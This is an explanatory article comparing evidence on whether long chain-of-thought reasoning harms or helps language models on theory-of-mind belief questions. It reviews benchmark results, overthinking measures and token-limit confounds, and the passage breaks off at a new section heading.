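# Overthinking and invented mental states when language models answer questions about beliefs

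## Belief questions and the ways a model can reason about them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to oneself and others. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025, *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*). Developmental psychologists later developed tests of it for children, and computer scientists now give the same kind of test to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A typical item is a short story followed by a question about what one of its characters believes.

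A model can answer a belief question immediately or write out its reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning can help it keep track of what each character saw. But the model can also keep reasoning past a good answer, attribute to a character a thought that nothing in the story supports, and make a mistake that it would have avoided by answering immediately. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether it has anything to do with reasoning about minds in particular.

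### The Sally-Anne task

Most of the tests are based on an experiment that Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

She will look in the basket, because she doesn't know the marble has moved. Young children tend to say "the box", where the marble really is, and begin to answer correctly at around four. Experimenters also ask where the marble is now and where it was at the start, to check that a child who says "the basket" followed the story rather than guessed.

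Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, turned the task into a data set for computers and varied what Sally gets to see. Applied to the marble, their three versions of the story give these answers:

| Question | Sally stays and watches the move | Sally is away during the move | Sally is away, then comes back after Anne has gone and sees the marble |
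|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the marble really? | box | box | box |
| Where does Sally think it is? | box | basket | box |
| Where does Anne think that Sally thinks it is? | box | basket | basket |

The top row is a reality question, which involves no mental state. "Where does Sally think it is?" is a true-belief question if Sally saw the marble being moved, because her belief is then correct, and a false-belief question if she didn't. The bottom row contains second-order questions, which are about beliefs about beliefs. In the last version, Anne is wrong about what Sally believes, even though Sally's belief about the marble is correct.

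The order of a question is the number of mental states it nests, so a reality question has order 0. Papers differ in which mental states they count. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) gives "I think you believe that she knows" as a third-order statement. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) leaves out the thought of the person doing the reasoning, so by its count the same statement would be second-order.

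Every belief in the table follows from the rule that a person's belief changes only when that person perceives something or hears it from someone. In the second-order questions, the rule applies to Anne's belief about what Sally believes. Anne saw Sally leave and has not seen her return, so Anne thinks Sally still believes the object is in the basket.

The rule needs some conventions to give a single answer every time. In the stories of Nematzadeh and colleagues, all containers are transparent, so anyone who enters a room immediately knows where everything is. Stories in which one character tells another something are harder to handle, because the speaker may be lying or have outdated information. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), whose test set *HI-TOM* (usually written HiToM) includes characters who deceive each other, attach a list of assumptions to every story. One is that a listener believes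 a speaker who left the room later than the listener did, because the speaker may have newer information. A model that ignored the list and considered whether the listener was suspicious would be violating the test's assumptions, even though this would be a sensible way to reason about people.

### Inference and invention

Take the version in which Sally stays and watches, and the question "Where does Sally think the marble is?" Here are three made-up responses, as illustrations:

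- A direct answer: "The box."
- A correct chain of thought: "Sally put the marble in the basket. She was in the room when Anne moved it to the box, and she watched. So she thinks it is in the box."
- A chain of thought that goes wrong: "Sally put the marble in the basket. She watched Anne move it to the box. But she may have been distracted and not taken it in. In that case she still thinks it is where she left it. The basket."

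The correct chain includes a belief that the story never states Sally has. The inference is still legitimate because, under the rule, someone who watches an object move forms a belief about where it went. Nothing in the story supports the distraction in the same way. An unsupported mental state is a belief, intention or feeling that appears in a model's reasoning or answer although the text neither states nor implies it. There is one in the wrong chain, where Sally still believes the object is in the basket. This is an example of false-belief over-attribution, which means attributing a false belief to someone who, based on the story, knows the truth.

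The sentence about distraction is not false, since people do miss things in front of their eyes. The error in the chain is that the model bases its answer on a mere possibility.

Two other mistakes look similar but have different causes. When Sally is present for the move, a model might lose track of events and write that she left before it. Its conclusion that she believes the marble is in the basket then follows from the mistaken fact. When Sally is away, a model might answer "the box" because it has read the whole story, including where the marble is. *FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) calls this the omniscient view. In its example, Kailey goes to get coffee while her friends discuss Linda's golden retriever, and the mistake is to say that Kailey believes the dog is a golden retriever.

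That last lapse cannot make a true-belief answer wrong, because Sally believes the object is where it really is. Kim and colleagues therefore regard questions about shared beliefs as unsuitable for validating theory of mind, since a model could answer correctly either by tracking Sally's belief or by reporting the object's real location. A wrong answer is more informative. If Sally watched the move and the model still answers "the basket", it has not simply reported reality. It may have lost track or invented something, or it may be repeating the answer to the familiar version of the story, which is also "the basket".

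In 2023, He and colleagues read 300 step-by-step responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and sorted the errors in roughly this way. They separated confusion about the order of events from hallucination, by which they mean fabricated details. In one of their examples of hallucination, a character called Benjamin sees a cat and never mentions it, but GPT-4 supposed that he had lied about the cat to distract the others from "his real plan". GPT-4 invented the lie, the motive and the plan. The hallucination category includes any fabricated fact, physical or mental, so its frequency is at best an upper limit on the number of invented mental states within it.

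Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide the work differently, into two steps. A reasoner must first decide whether a problem calls for modelling other minds, and how many levels deep, and then infer the right mental states at that depth. They argue that existing tests examine almost only the second step, because the wording of a question reveals the depth. Under this scheme, the chain about the distracted Sally passes the first step, since the question does ask for a first-order belief, but fails the second because it invents a premise. The scheme does not distinguish this error from bad logic.

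### Three ways to make a model reason

The oldest method is to prompt the model to reason, either by adding a line such as "let's think step by step" or by showing it a few worked examples. The model then writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This works with models that have had no special training for it.

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, produce a long chain of thought before they reply, without being prompted to. Their developers train them to do this by reinforcement learning, largely on problems with checkable answers. Some have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much the model thinks. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied this setting on o3 and o4-mini in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. With open models, whose thinking they could access, they cut it off after a fixed number of tokens (the word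 fragments that models read and write).

The choice of models affects how well a comparison can isolate the effect of reasoning. Qwen3 can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, so a difference in accuracy between the two modes is fairly good evidence of what reasoning does. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are separately trained models, so a gap between them could have other causes.

In perspective prompting, the remaining method, the user asks the model to work out what a particular character, such as Sally, knows, or to imagine being her, before it answers. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) splits this into two prompts, and the second contains only the events that the character knows about.

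These methods can be combined. A researcher can give a perspective prompt to a reasoning model, or ask an ordinary model to go step by step through what Sally saw. But the methods differ greatly in how much text the model produces and how it came to produce it, so a result from a one-line prompt to GPT-4 in 2023 may be weak evidence about a reasoning model in 2026.

The text of a chain of thought, which researchers call a trace, may not be a reliable record of the model's reasoning. Some companies show users only a summary. De Haan and colleagues found that GPT-5's summaries often left out most of its reasoning, and had to ask the model afterwards to explain its answers. Even a complete trace may not reflect what produced the answer. The degree to which it does is called its faithfulness. If a trace mentions that Sally was distracted and the answer is wrong, the distraction seems to be the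 cause, but the model might have given the same answer without it.

### Wasteful and harmful overthinking

The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) describes overthinking as a tendency to generate unnecessarily long, redundant or overly complex reasoning. Its example is a full chain of thought in response to "What is 2 + 3?" The definition covers answers that are slow, use a lot of compute or are wrong, but for belief questions it is important to treat the wrong answers separately.

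Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, offer a way to find where overthinking begins in a reasoning trace. They split the trace into steps at its line breaks. After each step, they stop the model and make it answer from what it has written so far. For a trace of N steps, let y be the correct answer, a₀ the model's answer with no reasoning, and aᵢ its answer after step i. The smallest i for which aᵢ = y is the fewest steps that were enough for this model on this question, and all later steps are overthinking. Those extra steps are merely wasteful ("verbose", in the paper's term) if the final answer a_N is still y, and harmful if it is not.

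If the model in the illustration above were stopped after "She watched Anne move it to the box", it would presumably answer "the box". Its final answer is "the basket", so the overthinking is harmful.

The measure works only in hindsight, since finding the sufficient point requires knowing the correct answer. It can also count a lucky guess as a correct answer destroyed by thinking. In a story with two containers, a model that guesses blindly before any reasoning will be right half the time, and it may then reason its way to the wrong container. Results from Caldarella and colleagues partly answer this objection. In their tests of models that reason about images, harmful overthinking was more common with free-form answers (a rate of 0.24) than with multiple-choice ones (0.11), which is the reverse of what lucky guessing would produce. This evidence seems less reassuring for questions with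 only two possible answers, where a blind guess is most likely to be right.

A long reasoning trace is not enough to show that a model overthought a question or invented a mental state. A fourth-order question may need every line of a long trace. Gong and colleagues report that longer reasoning can lower accuracy on hard belief questions, but invented mental states are only one possible cause. An invented mental state can also be harmless. For example, a model may wonder whether Sally was distracted, dismiss the idea and still give the correct answer, "the box".

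### The test sets

Six sets of questions account for most of the experiments:

- ToMi, which Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel published in 2019, consists of short Sally-Anne stories generated from templates, with questions about reality, memory, and first- and second-order belief.
- BigToM, by Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, has 5,000 items in everyday settings, which GPT-4 helped to write, with matched versions in which a character does or does not see a change (a barista, say, whose colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk).
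- HiToM asks questions of orders 0 to 4 about five characters who move objects around and sometimes lie, and with 15 options per question a blind guess is right only about 7% of the time, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes in one of the set's recent uses.
- FANToM contains about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations that characters leave and later rejoin, missing whatever the others said in between.
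- ToMATO, by Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025), in *ToMATO*, has 5,400 questions about the beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge of characters in 753 conversations between role-playing language models.
- ToMBench, by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ToMBench*, is a collection of 2,860 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, which its authors wrote by hand to cover eight psychological tasks and 31 abilities.

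### What makes a question simple

When people say that models overthink simple questions, "simple" can mean that the question nests few beliefs, that the belief it asks about matches reality, or that the answer follows strictly from the text.

The question "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is simple in all of these ways if she watched it move. Other questions are simple in one way and hard in another. The classic false-belief question is only first order, and its answer follows from the story, but the belief conflicts with reality. A fourth-order question is deeply nested, but if all five characters stayed in the room together and nobody lied, every belief in the chain matches the facts, so the answer is the object's real location.

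Test sets differ most in strictness. ToMi and HiToM are strict because a program works out each answer from the events. In ToMATO, the correct answer is a thought that the role-playing model wrote down before speaking. The experimenters then removed that thought from the conversation, so a reader can only judge what the character probably had in mind. In one ToMBench story, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him. In the question, the reader learns that Mike feels guilty and has to choose the reason from four options. Each option adds something the story never mentions, such as his brother working very hard to pay for the lessons. Answering this question requires assuming an unstated circumstance, but doing the same with the story of Sally and her marble produces the wrong answer.

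## The case that long reasoning harms belief inference

The best evidence for this view comes from Gong and colleagues, who tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on HiToM, ToMATO and ToMBench and published the results in February 2026. They accept that some reasoning helps with belief questions, but claim that reasoning models think for too long and that this lowers accuracy, mostly on the hardest questions.

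### The paired scores

Five of the nine are reasoning models, and each has a non-reasoning counterpart from the same developer. GPT-4o is the baseline for both o3 and o4-mini. Each of the two Qwen3 pairs is a single model run with reasoning off and then on. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the non-reasoning model first.

| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 0.607 → 0.547 | 0.822 → 0.792 | 0.797 → 0.803 |
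| GPT-4o → o3 | 0.607 → 0.747 | 0.822 → 0.817 | 0.797 → 0.818 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 0.694 → 0.549 | 0.782 → 0.749 | 0.763 → 0.801 |
| Qwen3-8B, off → on | 0.558 → 0.481 | 0.705 → 0.648 | 0.674 → 0.729 |
| Qwen3-32B, off → on | 0.586 → 0.680 | 0.732 → 0.714 | 0.754 → 0.775 |

The reasoning model scores lower than its counterpart in every pairing on ToMATO, higher in every pairing on ToMBench, and lower in three of five on HiToM. This mixed result is surprising because R1 is clearly better than V3 at mathematics and programming. The cleanest evidence of harm on HiToM comes from Qwen3-8B, whose score falls 7.7 points when reasoning is on. But the larger Qwen3 model gains 9.4 points in the same comparison.

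The HiToM column also doesn't cleanly compare reasoning with no reasoning. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, note that the released HiToM data contain every question twice, once with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and once without. Gong and colleagues seem to have averaged over both copies. They report that step-by-step prompts raised V3 from 0.665 to 0.723 and Qwen3-32B from 0.525 to 0.647, and the midpoints, 0.694 and 0.586, are exactly the scores in the table. If so, half of the "non-reasoning" answers came with a short chain of thought, and the study mostly compares short reasoning with long reasoning. This doesn't remove the finding, because V3 beats R1 even without the step-by-step prompt (0.665 against 0.549).

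The benefit of the short reasoning is a little uncertain. You et al. found that the two copies of a question have different answers marked as correct in 138 of 600 cases. V3's gain from the step-by-step prompt is about 35 questions, so these differences could account for some of it.

### Longer responses and higher effort

On HiToM, R1's wrong answers are concentrated in very long responses, with a large peak around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Its correct answers tend to be much shorter. Long wrong responses also become more common as the order of the question rises. Gong and colleagues found that this pattern was weaker on ToMATO, where questions go up to second order, and weakest on ToMBench.

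This is only a correlation, so another experiment changed the amount of reasoning directly. On HiToM, o3's accuracy fell from 0.838 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.693 at the highest, which is about 174 more wrong answers on a set of 1,200 questions. Effort made almost no difference on ToMATO or ToMBench.

The highest HiToM score that Gong and colleagues quote for any model or method is 0.838. A reasoning model achieved it while thinking relatively little, which fits their view that the problem is the amount of reasoning.

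### Capping the thinking and removing the options

Capping the open models' thinking gave more precise control. Qwen3-8B scored 0.706 on HiToM with its thinking limited to 1,500 tokens, compared with 0.481 with its normal reasoning and 0.558 with reasoning off.

The best limit for Qwen3-32B was 2,000 tokens on HiToM but 1,000 on ToMATO, where it raised accuracy only from 0.714 to 0.728. (For Qwen3-8B on HiToM, one sentence in the paper gives the best limit as 1,000 tokens, although the 0.706 score comes from 1,500.) Gong and colleagues concluded that no single limit would suit every case and that a model should adapt its thinking to the question.

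In R1's traces, Gong and colleagues noticed what they call option matching, in which the model goes through the listed containers looking for a reason to choose each one instead of working out the answer from the story. In a separate experiment, they removed the 15 answer options from HiToM and asked for the location directly. R1's score rose from 0.549 to 0.691. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.481 to 0.629 with reasoning on, but fell from 0.557 to 0.510 with reasoning off.

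The gains from removing the options are surprising because the test should, if anything, become harder when the model can no longer guess from a list or rule out containers. They also suggest a problem partly separate from length, since a model might match options in a short trace too.

Options do not affect all models in the same way, however. You et al. tested late-2026 models on a new set of belief questions. Offering seven options raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 34.0% to 92.4%, made no significant difference to GPT-6 Sol's, and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 36.2% to 30.0%. Because they did not request extended thinking, they did not directly test whether options mislead a model that is reasoning at length.

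### Slow-to-Fast and Think-to-Match

Gong and colleagues then built two methods to correct the problems they had identified. The first, Slow-to-Fast, uses the word "wait" as a sign of excessive deliberation, because reasoning models often write it before rechecking their work or changing approach. The procedure is:

1. Before the model writes each token, a program looks at which token the model considers most likely.
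2. If the model has already written "wait" twice and is about to write it again, the program inserts a preset sentence instead, which pushes the model to answer intuitively. The count goes back to zero.
3. Otherwise the model writes its next token as usual, and the program adds one to the count if that token is "wait".
4. The loop continues until the model finishes or the text reaches a maximum length.

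Because the count resets, a model that carries on deliberating after the preset sentence will receive it again at the next third "wait".

On HiToM, the method raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, from 0.571 to 0.701. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.481 to 0.557, two other distilled models gained 4.4 and 5.5 points, and Qwen3-32B barely changed (0.680 to 0.682). Scores on the other benchmarks changed little, except that Qwen3-8B gained 5.2 points on ToMATO and R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 2.9 points on ToMBench. Gong and colleagues suspect that interrupting a model's natural reasoning does some harm, which cancels out the benefit on easier questions.

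For Qwen3-8B, the adaptive method scored much lower than the simple limit of 1,500 tokens (0.557 against 0.706). It only brought the model back to its score with reasoning off. This weakens the argument that models need adaptive control, at least when the signal is the word "wait".

Think-to-Match adds a second change, which is to hide the options while the model thinks:

1. The model receives the story and the question without the options, and starts to reason.
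2. The program watches for two events: a third "wait", or an attempt by the model to end its thinking.
3. At whichever comes first, the program inserts the preset sentence followed by the options. It does this only once.
4. The model continues from there and chooses an option.

In one HiToM example, the question is where a green pepper really is. The model traces the pepper from a blue suitcase to a bottle, a pantry and back to the suitcase. Only then is it given the 15 containers to choose from, and it picks the right one. Gong and colleagues report a clear improvement on HiToM and none on ToMATO or ToMBench.

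Hiding the answer options from a model helps when the story determines the answer, but can encourage invention when it doesn't. One ToMBench question asks why a girl called Xiao Hong smiles at her friend Xiao Fang as they watch other children on a playground. Without the options, the model speculates that the smile might signal an agreement to go to the park, which is not one of the four options. The intended answer comes from a short list of possible motives, and a model that cannot see the list may settle on a different one.

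### The harm by order of belief

The HiToM scores suggest that reasoning models don't overthink simple questions. If they did, they would probably do badly on questions with few nested beliefs, but the scores show the opposite. The table gives the percentage points the reasoning model gains or loses against its non-reasoning counterpart at each order, with 240 questions per order.

| Pair | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
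|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini against GPT-4o | +2.1 | +3.9 | −11.1 | −11.5 | −13.4 |
| o3 against GPT-4o | +1.7 | +22.0 | +16.2 | +21.7 | +8.4 |
| R1 against V3 | +0.9 | +11.2 | −9.2 | −34.1 | −41.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, on against off | +0.4 | +1.2 | −10.8 | −13.3 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, on against off | +2.9 | +14.6 | +5.4 | +20.0 | +4.2 |

All five reasoning models are ahead on reality questions (order 0) and first-order questions. R1 scores 0.988 against V3's 0.979 at order 0, a difference of two questions, and 0.762 against 0.650 at order 1. Three of the five fall behind from order 2 onwards. At order 4, R1 scores 0.196 and V3 scores 0.608.

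The other sets show broadly the same pattern. On ToMBench, whose questions are first order, all five reasoning models score higher than their non-reasoning counterparts in the belief category, with R1 at 0.902 and V3 at 0.812. On ToMATO's first-order belief questions, four reasoning models match or slightly beat their counterparts, while R1 scores lower than V3 (0.789 against 0.826). On its second-order belief questions, all five score lower, by 1.3 to 10.2 points.

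This study therefore provides little support for the idea that long reasoning harms answers to shallow belief questions. The scores do not separate true-belief from false-belief questions, so it remains unclear whether reasoning harms answers when a character's belief matches reality. The scores also do not show how many wrong answers involved an invented mental state.

V3's results at the higher orders should also be treated with some caution. It scores 0.600, 0.633 and 0.608 at orders 2, 3 and 4, although tracking more beliefs ought to be harder. One possible reason is that many of the higher-order questions have easy answers. You et al. worked out which event in the story determines each layer of belief in a HiToM question. For example, if every character watched the last move and knew that the others were watching, that move determines all four layers. They found that only 3 of the 120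 fourth-order questions depend on four different events. In 85% of the 120, the correct answer matches the answer to a less nested question or the object's real location.

V3 could thus score well at order 4 by answering a simpler question than the one it was asked. R1 still failed on questions that V3 got right, but it may have failed because it missed a shortcut that V3 took. If so, the gap in their scores is not evidence that V3 is better at following four layers of belief.

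The conflicting answer keys matter most here too, affecting 55 of the 120 questions at order 4 but none at orders 0 and 1. A model that gives the same answer to both copies of a question can score at most 0.771 at order 4 and 0.885 overall. The limit is the same for R1 and V3, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it makes o3's 0.838 at low effort look close to the best possible score.

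### Length as a symptom

A hard question can make a model both write more and be more likely to get the answer wrong, in which case long responses would accompany errors without causing them. *MolecularIQ* (2026) reports that models' failed answers to questions about molecules are much longer than their successful ones, and interprets this as models writing more when they struggle. R1's long errors on HiToM could have the same explanation, especially since they become more common at higher orders.

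This objection is enough to discount the correlation between length and error, but it is much weaker against the experiments on effort and thinking limits, because they keep the questions the same and change only how much the model reasons. If o3 answers a question correctly at low effort and incorrectly at high effort, the question's difficulty cannot fully explain the error.

A question-by-question comparison gives a more balanced picture than the averages. At order 4, Qwen3-32B answered 58 questions correctly in both modes, another 49 only with reasoning on, and 39 only with reasoning off. At order 2, the numbers were 87, 57 and 44. So reasoning seems to make this model miss some questions it could have answered, but it gains slightly more correct answers than it loses. Gong and colleagues take this as a reason to choose the mode to suit the question, though they have no way to tell in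 advance which mode will be right.

### The 2,048-token limit

The more serious objection is to the output limit. Gong and colleagues report limiting output to 2,048 tokens for all models wherever this was adjustable. A reasoning model that reaches such a limit while still thinking may never give an answer, and the experimenters would presumably mark the question wrong. Long reasoning would then have caused the error only because the limit cut it off.

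R1's errors cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is worrying because the 2,048-token limit would cut responses off at about that length. A token of English text is usually about four characters, so 2,048 tokens come to about 8,200 characters. The peak matches the limit if tokens in these responses averaged between 3.9 and 4.9 characters, which is plausible. A limit would also produce such a peak, because all the responses that would have run longer would end at about the same length.

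Whether it happened depends on what the limit covered, and this differs between models:

- For o3 and o4-mini, it very likely included the reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, explains that the maximum counts hidden reasoning tokens and that a model can use them all up before it writes anything visible. It recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, about twelve times what Gong and colleagues allowed. A thread on the company's developer forum, *O4-mini returns empty response because reasoning token used all the completion token*, concerns exactly this failure.
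- For R1, it depends on when and where they ran the model. In February 2025, DeepSeek's documentation said that the limit applied only to the final answer and that the chain of thought could take up to 32,000 tokens. In another version of the documentation, DeepSeek counts both together. SiliconFlow, a company that hosts R1 and other models, limits the final reply and the thinking separately.
- For the open models, the limit probably included the reasoning. In the published procedure for Slow-to-Fast, the maximum length applies to everything the model has generated.

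In the caption to their chart of the thinking caps, Gong and colleagues also describe the ordinary runs of the open models as having no token limit. But their scores for these runs are the same as in their main comparison, where the 2,048-token limit was supposed to apply. They may have meant only that there was no additional limit on thinking, since the two descriptions are otherwise hard to reconcile.

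The temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, raises a related problem. SiliconFlow advises a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 for R1, to prevent endless loops and incoherent text, but Gong and colleagues used 0 where they could. If they ran R1 on DeepSeek's own service, which ignores the setting, this would have had no effect. On another host, some of R1's longest responses might have been loops.

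### Which results would survive

If the token limit did cut off reasoning, the fall in o3's accuracy would be easy to explain, since higher effort uses more tokens and leaves more questions unanswered. Effort would make little difference on ToMATO and ToMBench if the models finished within the limit there. The sharp fall in accuracy of R1, o4-mini and Qwen3-8B at the higher orders of HiToM would also be doubtful evidence that long reasoning does harm, because those questions prompt the longest reasoning.

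The remedies do not resolve the doubt. Capping the thinking at 1,500 tokens guarantees that the model has room to answer, so it would raise accuracy even if longer reasoning did no harm. Slow-to-Fast gives no such guarantee, since a model can use up 2,048 tokens without writing "wait" three times. That might be why it did much worse than the fixed cap for Qwen3-8B. Removing the options could also have shortened the traces enough for more of them to finish, because the model no longer had 15 containers to consider.

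Cut-off responses seem less likely to have distorted some findings. Qwen3-8B scored 0.706 with up to 1,500 tokens of thinking and 0.558 with none, and a limit of 2,048 tokens should not have cut off either kind of response. Reasoning therefore helped considerably on the test set where it is supposed to do the most harm. Cut-off answers also would not explain the reasoning models' advantage on ToMBench, since they could only have reduced that advantage.

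The most robust evidence of harm is probably the small deficit on ToMATO's second-order questions. It appears in all five pairs, and far fewer of the responses there cluster at very long lengths. Even so, Qwen3-8B recovered most of its overall loss on ToMATO under Slow-to-Fast (0.648 to 0.700, against 0.705 with reasoning off), and some of that recovery may come from answers that the length limit would otherwise have cut off.

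If instead R1 ran on a service that didn't count its chain of thought toward the token limit, its results stand as reported, including the gain from removing the options. Either counting the responses that ended without an answer or repeating the experiment with a limit of at least 25,000 tokens would settle the question for every model. Until someone does one of these, the fall from 0.838 to 0.693 is weak evidence that thinking longer makes o3 reason worse.

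### The proposed explanation

Gong and colleagues suggest that long reasoning harms belief inference because steps in social reasoning are harder to verify than steps in mathematics. A model working on a mathematical problem can check its intermediate steps, so further reasoning can build on firm results. In their account, extended reasoning about beliefs instead amplifies small errors, and the model drifts away from the perspective it is supposed to follow and replaces a correct first intuition with something worse.

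The paper's own results fit this reasonable hypothesis poorly. HiToM's answers follow strictly from the story, so a model can check every step against the text, while the feelings and motives in ToMATO and ToMBench are much harder to verify. If uncheckable steps were the cause, extra effort should reduce accuracy most on ToMATO and ToMBench. It made almost no difference on those two sets, and o3's accuracy fell only on HiToM.

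The claim that long reasoning overwrites correct intuitions could be tested by stopping the traces early, as Caldarella and colleagues did, and counting how often a correct answer later becomes wrong. Gong and colleagues did not do this. The 39 fourth-order questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly only with reasoning off may be such cases, but a correct answer in a separate run doesn't show that the model ever had that answer during its long reasoning.

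Results from more recent models also make a general collapse at high orders look unlikely. You and colleagues wrote new stories in which every layer of a nested belief depends on a different event, and asked for free-text answers. In September 2026 they tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The models did far better on fourth-order questions when they reasoned more. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% for direct answers to 39.3% with a chain-of-thought prompt and 60.5% with extended thinking. The comparison is not exact, because the first figure includes versions of the stories written as dialogue. They also did not vary the amount of extended thinking, so accuracy might still peak and then decline, as o3's appeared to.

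## The case that reasoning improves social inference

The opposing view is that most wrong answers about mental states come from a step the model left out. A model that answers immediately has to work out what a character knows, and what follows from that, without writing out any steps. Reasoning lets it take the steps in order and catch mistakes before answering. On this view, reasoning prevents more errors than it causes, even if long traces sometimes contain invented beliefs.

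De Haan and colleagues make the most direct case that reasoning improves social inference, in a paper from January 2026. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 at high effort, Grok-3-mini (a small reasoning model from xAI), and Claude with its thinking turned on and off. Claude was the only model whose thinking they could switch off entirely, so it provides the only direct comparison of performance with and without thinking.

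### The psychological tests

Three of the tests come from a battery that researchers had used in 2023 to compare language models with children aged 7 to 10:

- The Sally-Anne stories ask about first- and second-order false beliefs.
- In the Strange Stories, a character says or does something for a reason that the reader has to infer, such as a white lie, sarcasm or a double bluff.
- The Imposing Memory test asks true-or-false questions about longer stories, some about plain facts and others about several nested mental states.

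De Haan and colleagues gave a model two points if its answer and reasoning were both correct, and none if its reasoning was wrong. It earned one point if its reasoning came close, or if it changed its answer when they asked it to explain. They then divided the average by two, so a perfect score is 1.

The first two tests were too easy to show much about the effect of thinking. On the Sally-Anne stories, only Grok-3-mini fell short of a perfect score, and Claude had one even with thinking off. On the Strange Stories, Claude did about equally well in both modes. With thinking on, it scored higher on double bluffs (0.83 against 0.67) but lower on sarcasm (0.83 against 1.00). On the Imposing Memory test, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

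The sarcasm error is a small example of the problem the other side worries about. A boy is cleaning the kitchen when a pack of flour falls out of a cabinet and bursts everywhere. His father walks in and remarks on how clean everything is. Claude considered sarcasm in its reasoning, but concluded that the father hadn't noticed the mess. De Haan and colleagues find this error somewhat understandable, but the story does not support Claude's conclusion, and Claude avoided the mistake with thinking off.

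### The altered stories

Models may have seen these famous tests in training, so de Haan and colleagues also wrote new stories with small changes that alter the right answer. They based the changes on principles from the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who had used such changes in 2023 to make GPT-3 fail. The paper gives scores for seven stories with two questions each. On two of the stories, no model did well, so the table lists them separately.

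| Model | Ten questions on the other five stories | Four questions on the two hardest stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, thinking on | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, thinking off | 7 | 0 |

In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes a label. He then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, because he would trust the label over his memory. When the researchers asked why, Claude pointed out that Jake had just packed the toys himself, and that he would believe the label only if he had forgotten or someone else had written it. It then changed its answer to toys, which is correct.

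Here the quick answer contained the invented mental state, and further reasoning removed it. The order probably mattered, since Claude's first explanation came after its answer and may only have justified that answer. Reasoning before answering gives a model the chance to reject an invented mental state.

Claude shows similar restraint in another of its reasoning summaries. The question was whether a character called Ama thought that Matthias believed Hannah liked him. Claude noted that the story reveals only what Hannah believes about Ama's thoughts, found no evidence for the belief in the question, and answered no.

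The size of Claude's improvement is less certain. With thinking off, it lost three points on the ten easier questions, all through half marks on six of them. The scoring may also favour reasoning models, because a model that revises its answer while reasoning can still get full marks, while one that revises it in its response gets half. This reflects a real advantage for the user, who sees only the corrected answer, but it may overstate the gap in underlying ability.

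### The "classic" false-belief task

In one of the two hardest stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu then comes back into the room, and the question is where he will look for the flower. The intended answer is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view on top of it.

Claude listed the events correctly but called the story "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest, which is false-belief over-attribution. Claude also failed with thinking off, as did every other model, so thinking didn't cause the error, but it didn't fix it either.

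De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. The other hard story, in which the flower is first in a transparent bag and then in an aquarium, fits this explanation. But the reasoning models did well on a story about a see-through shoe box, which is also visual. That story states that "you can see what is inside", whereas the flower stories leave the reader to work this out. The flower stories also say that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which is true but makes the familiar answer seem more plausible. The models may simply have failed to infer what these stories left unstated.

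### Robustness without a new ability

De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust, meaning they find the right answer more reliably when the wording or the story changes. They don't think it gives models a new kind of theory of mind. They base this partly on a 2025 study by Yang Yue and others, which found that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions that their base models could already reach. Claude's correction about the shoe box fits this account, since Claude could evidently solve the problem without extended thinking but didn't the first time.

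A standard test of this idea, pass@k, draws k answers from each model and counts a question as solved if any of them is right. If the base model catches up as k grows, the training has made correct answers more frequent without making new ones possible. De Haan and colleagues recommend this test but did not run it. Claude with thinking off is also not a base model, because it has had the same training as Claude with thinking on. Their conclusion is a plausible interpretation that they have not yet tested.

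If this explanation is right, reasoning should also make some errors more consistent. A model that reliably uses its most familiar way of reaching an answer will do better on most stories, but it may give the wrong answer every time on a story that only looks familiar.

### From knowing a belief to using it

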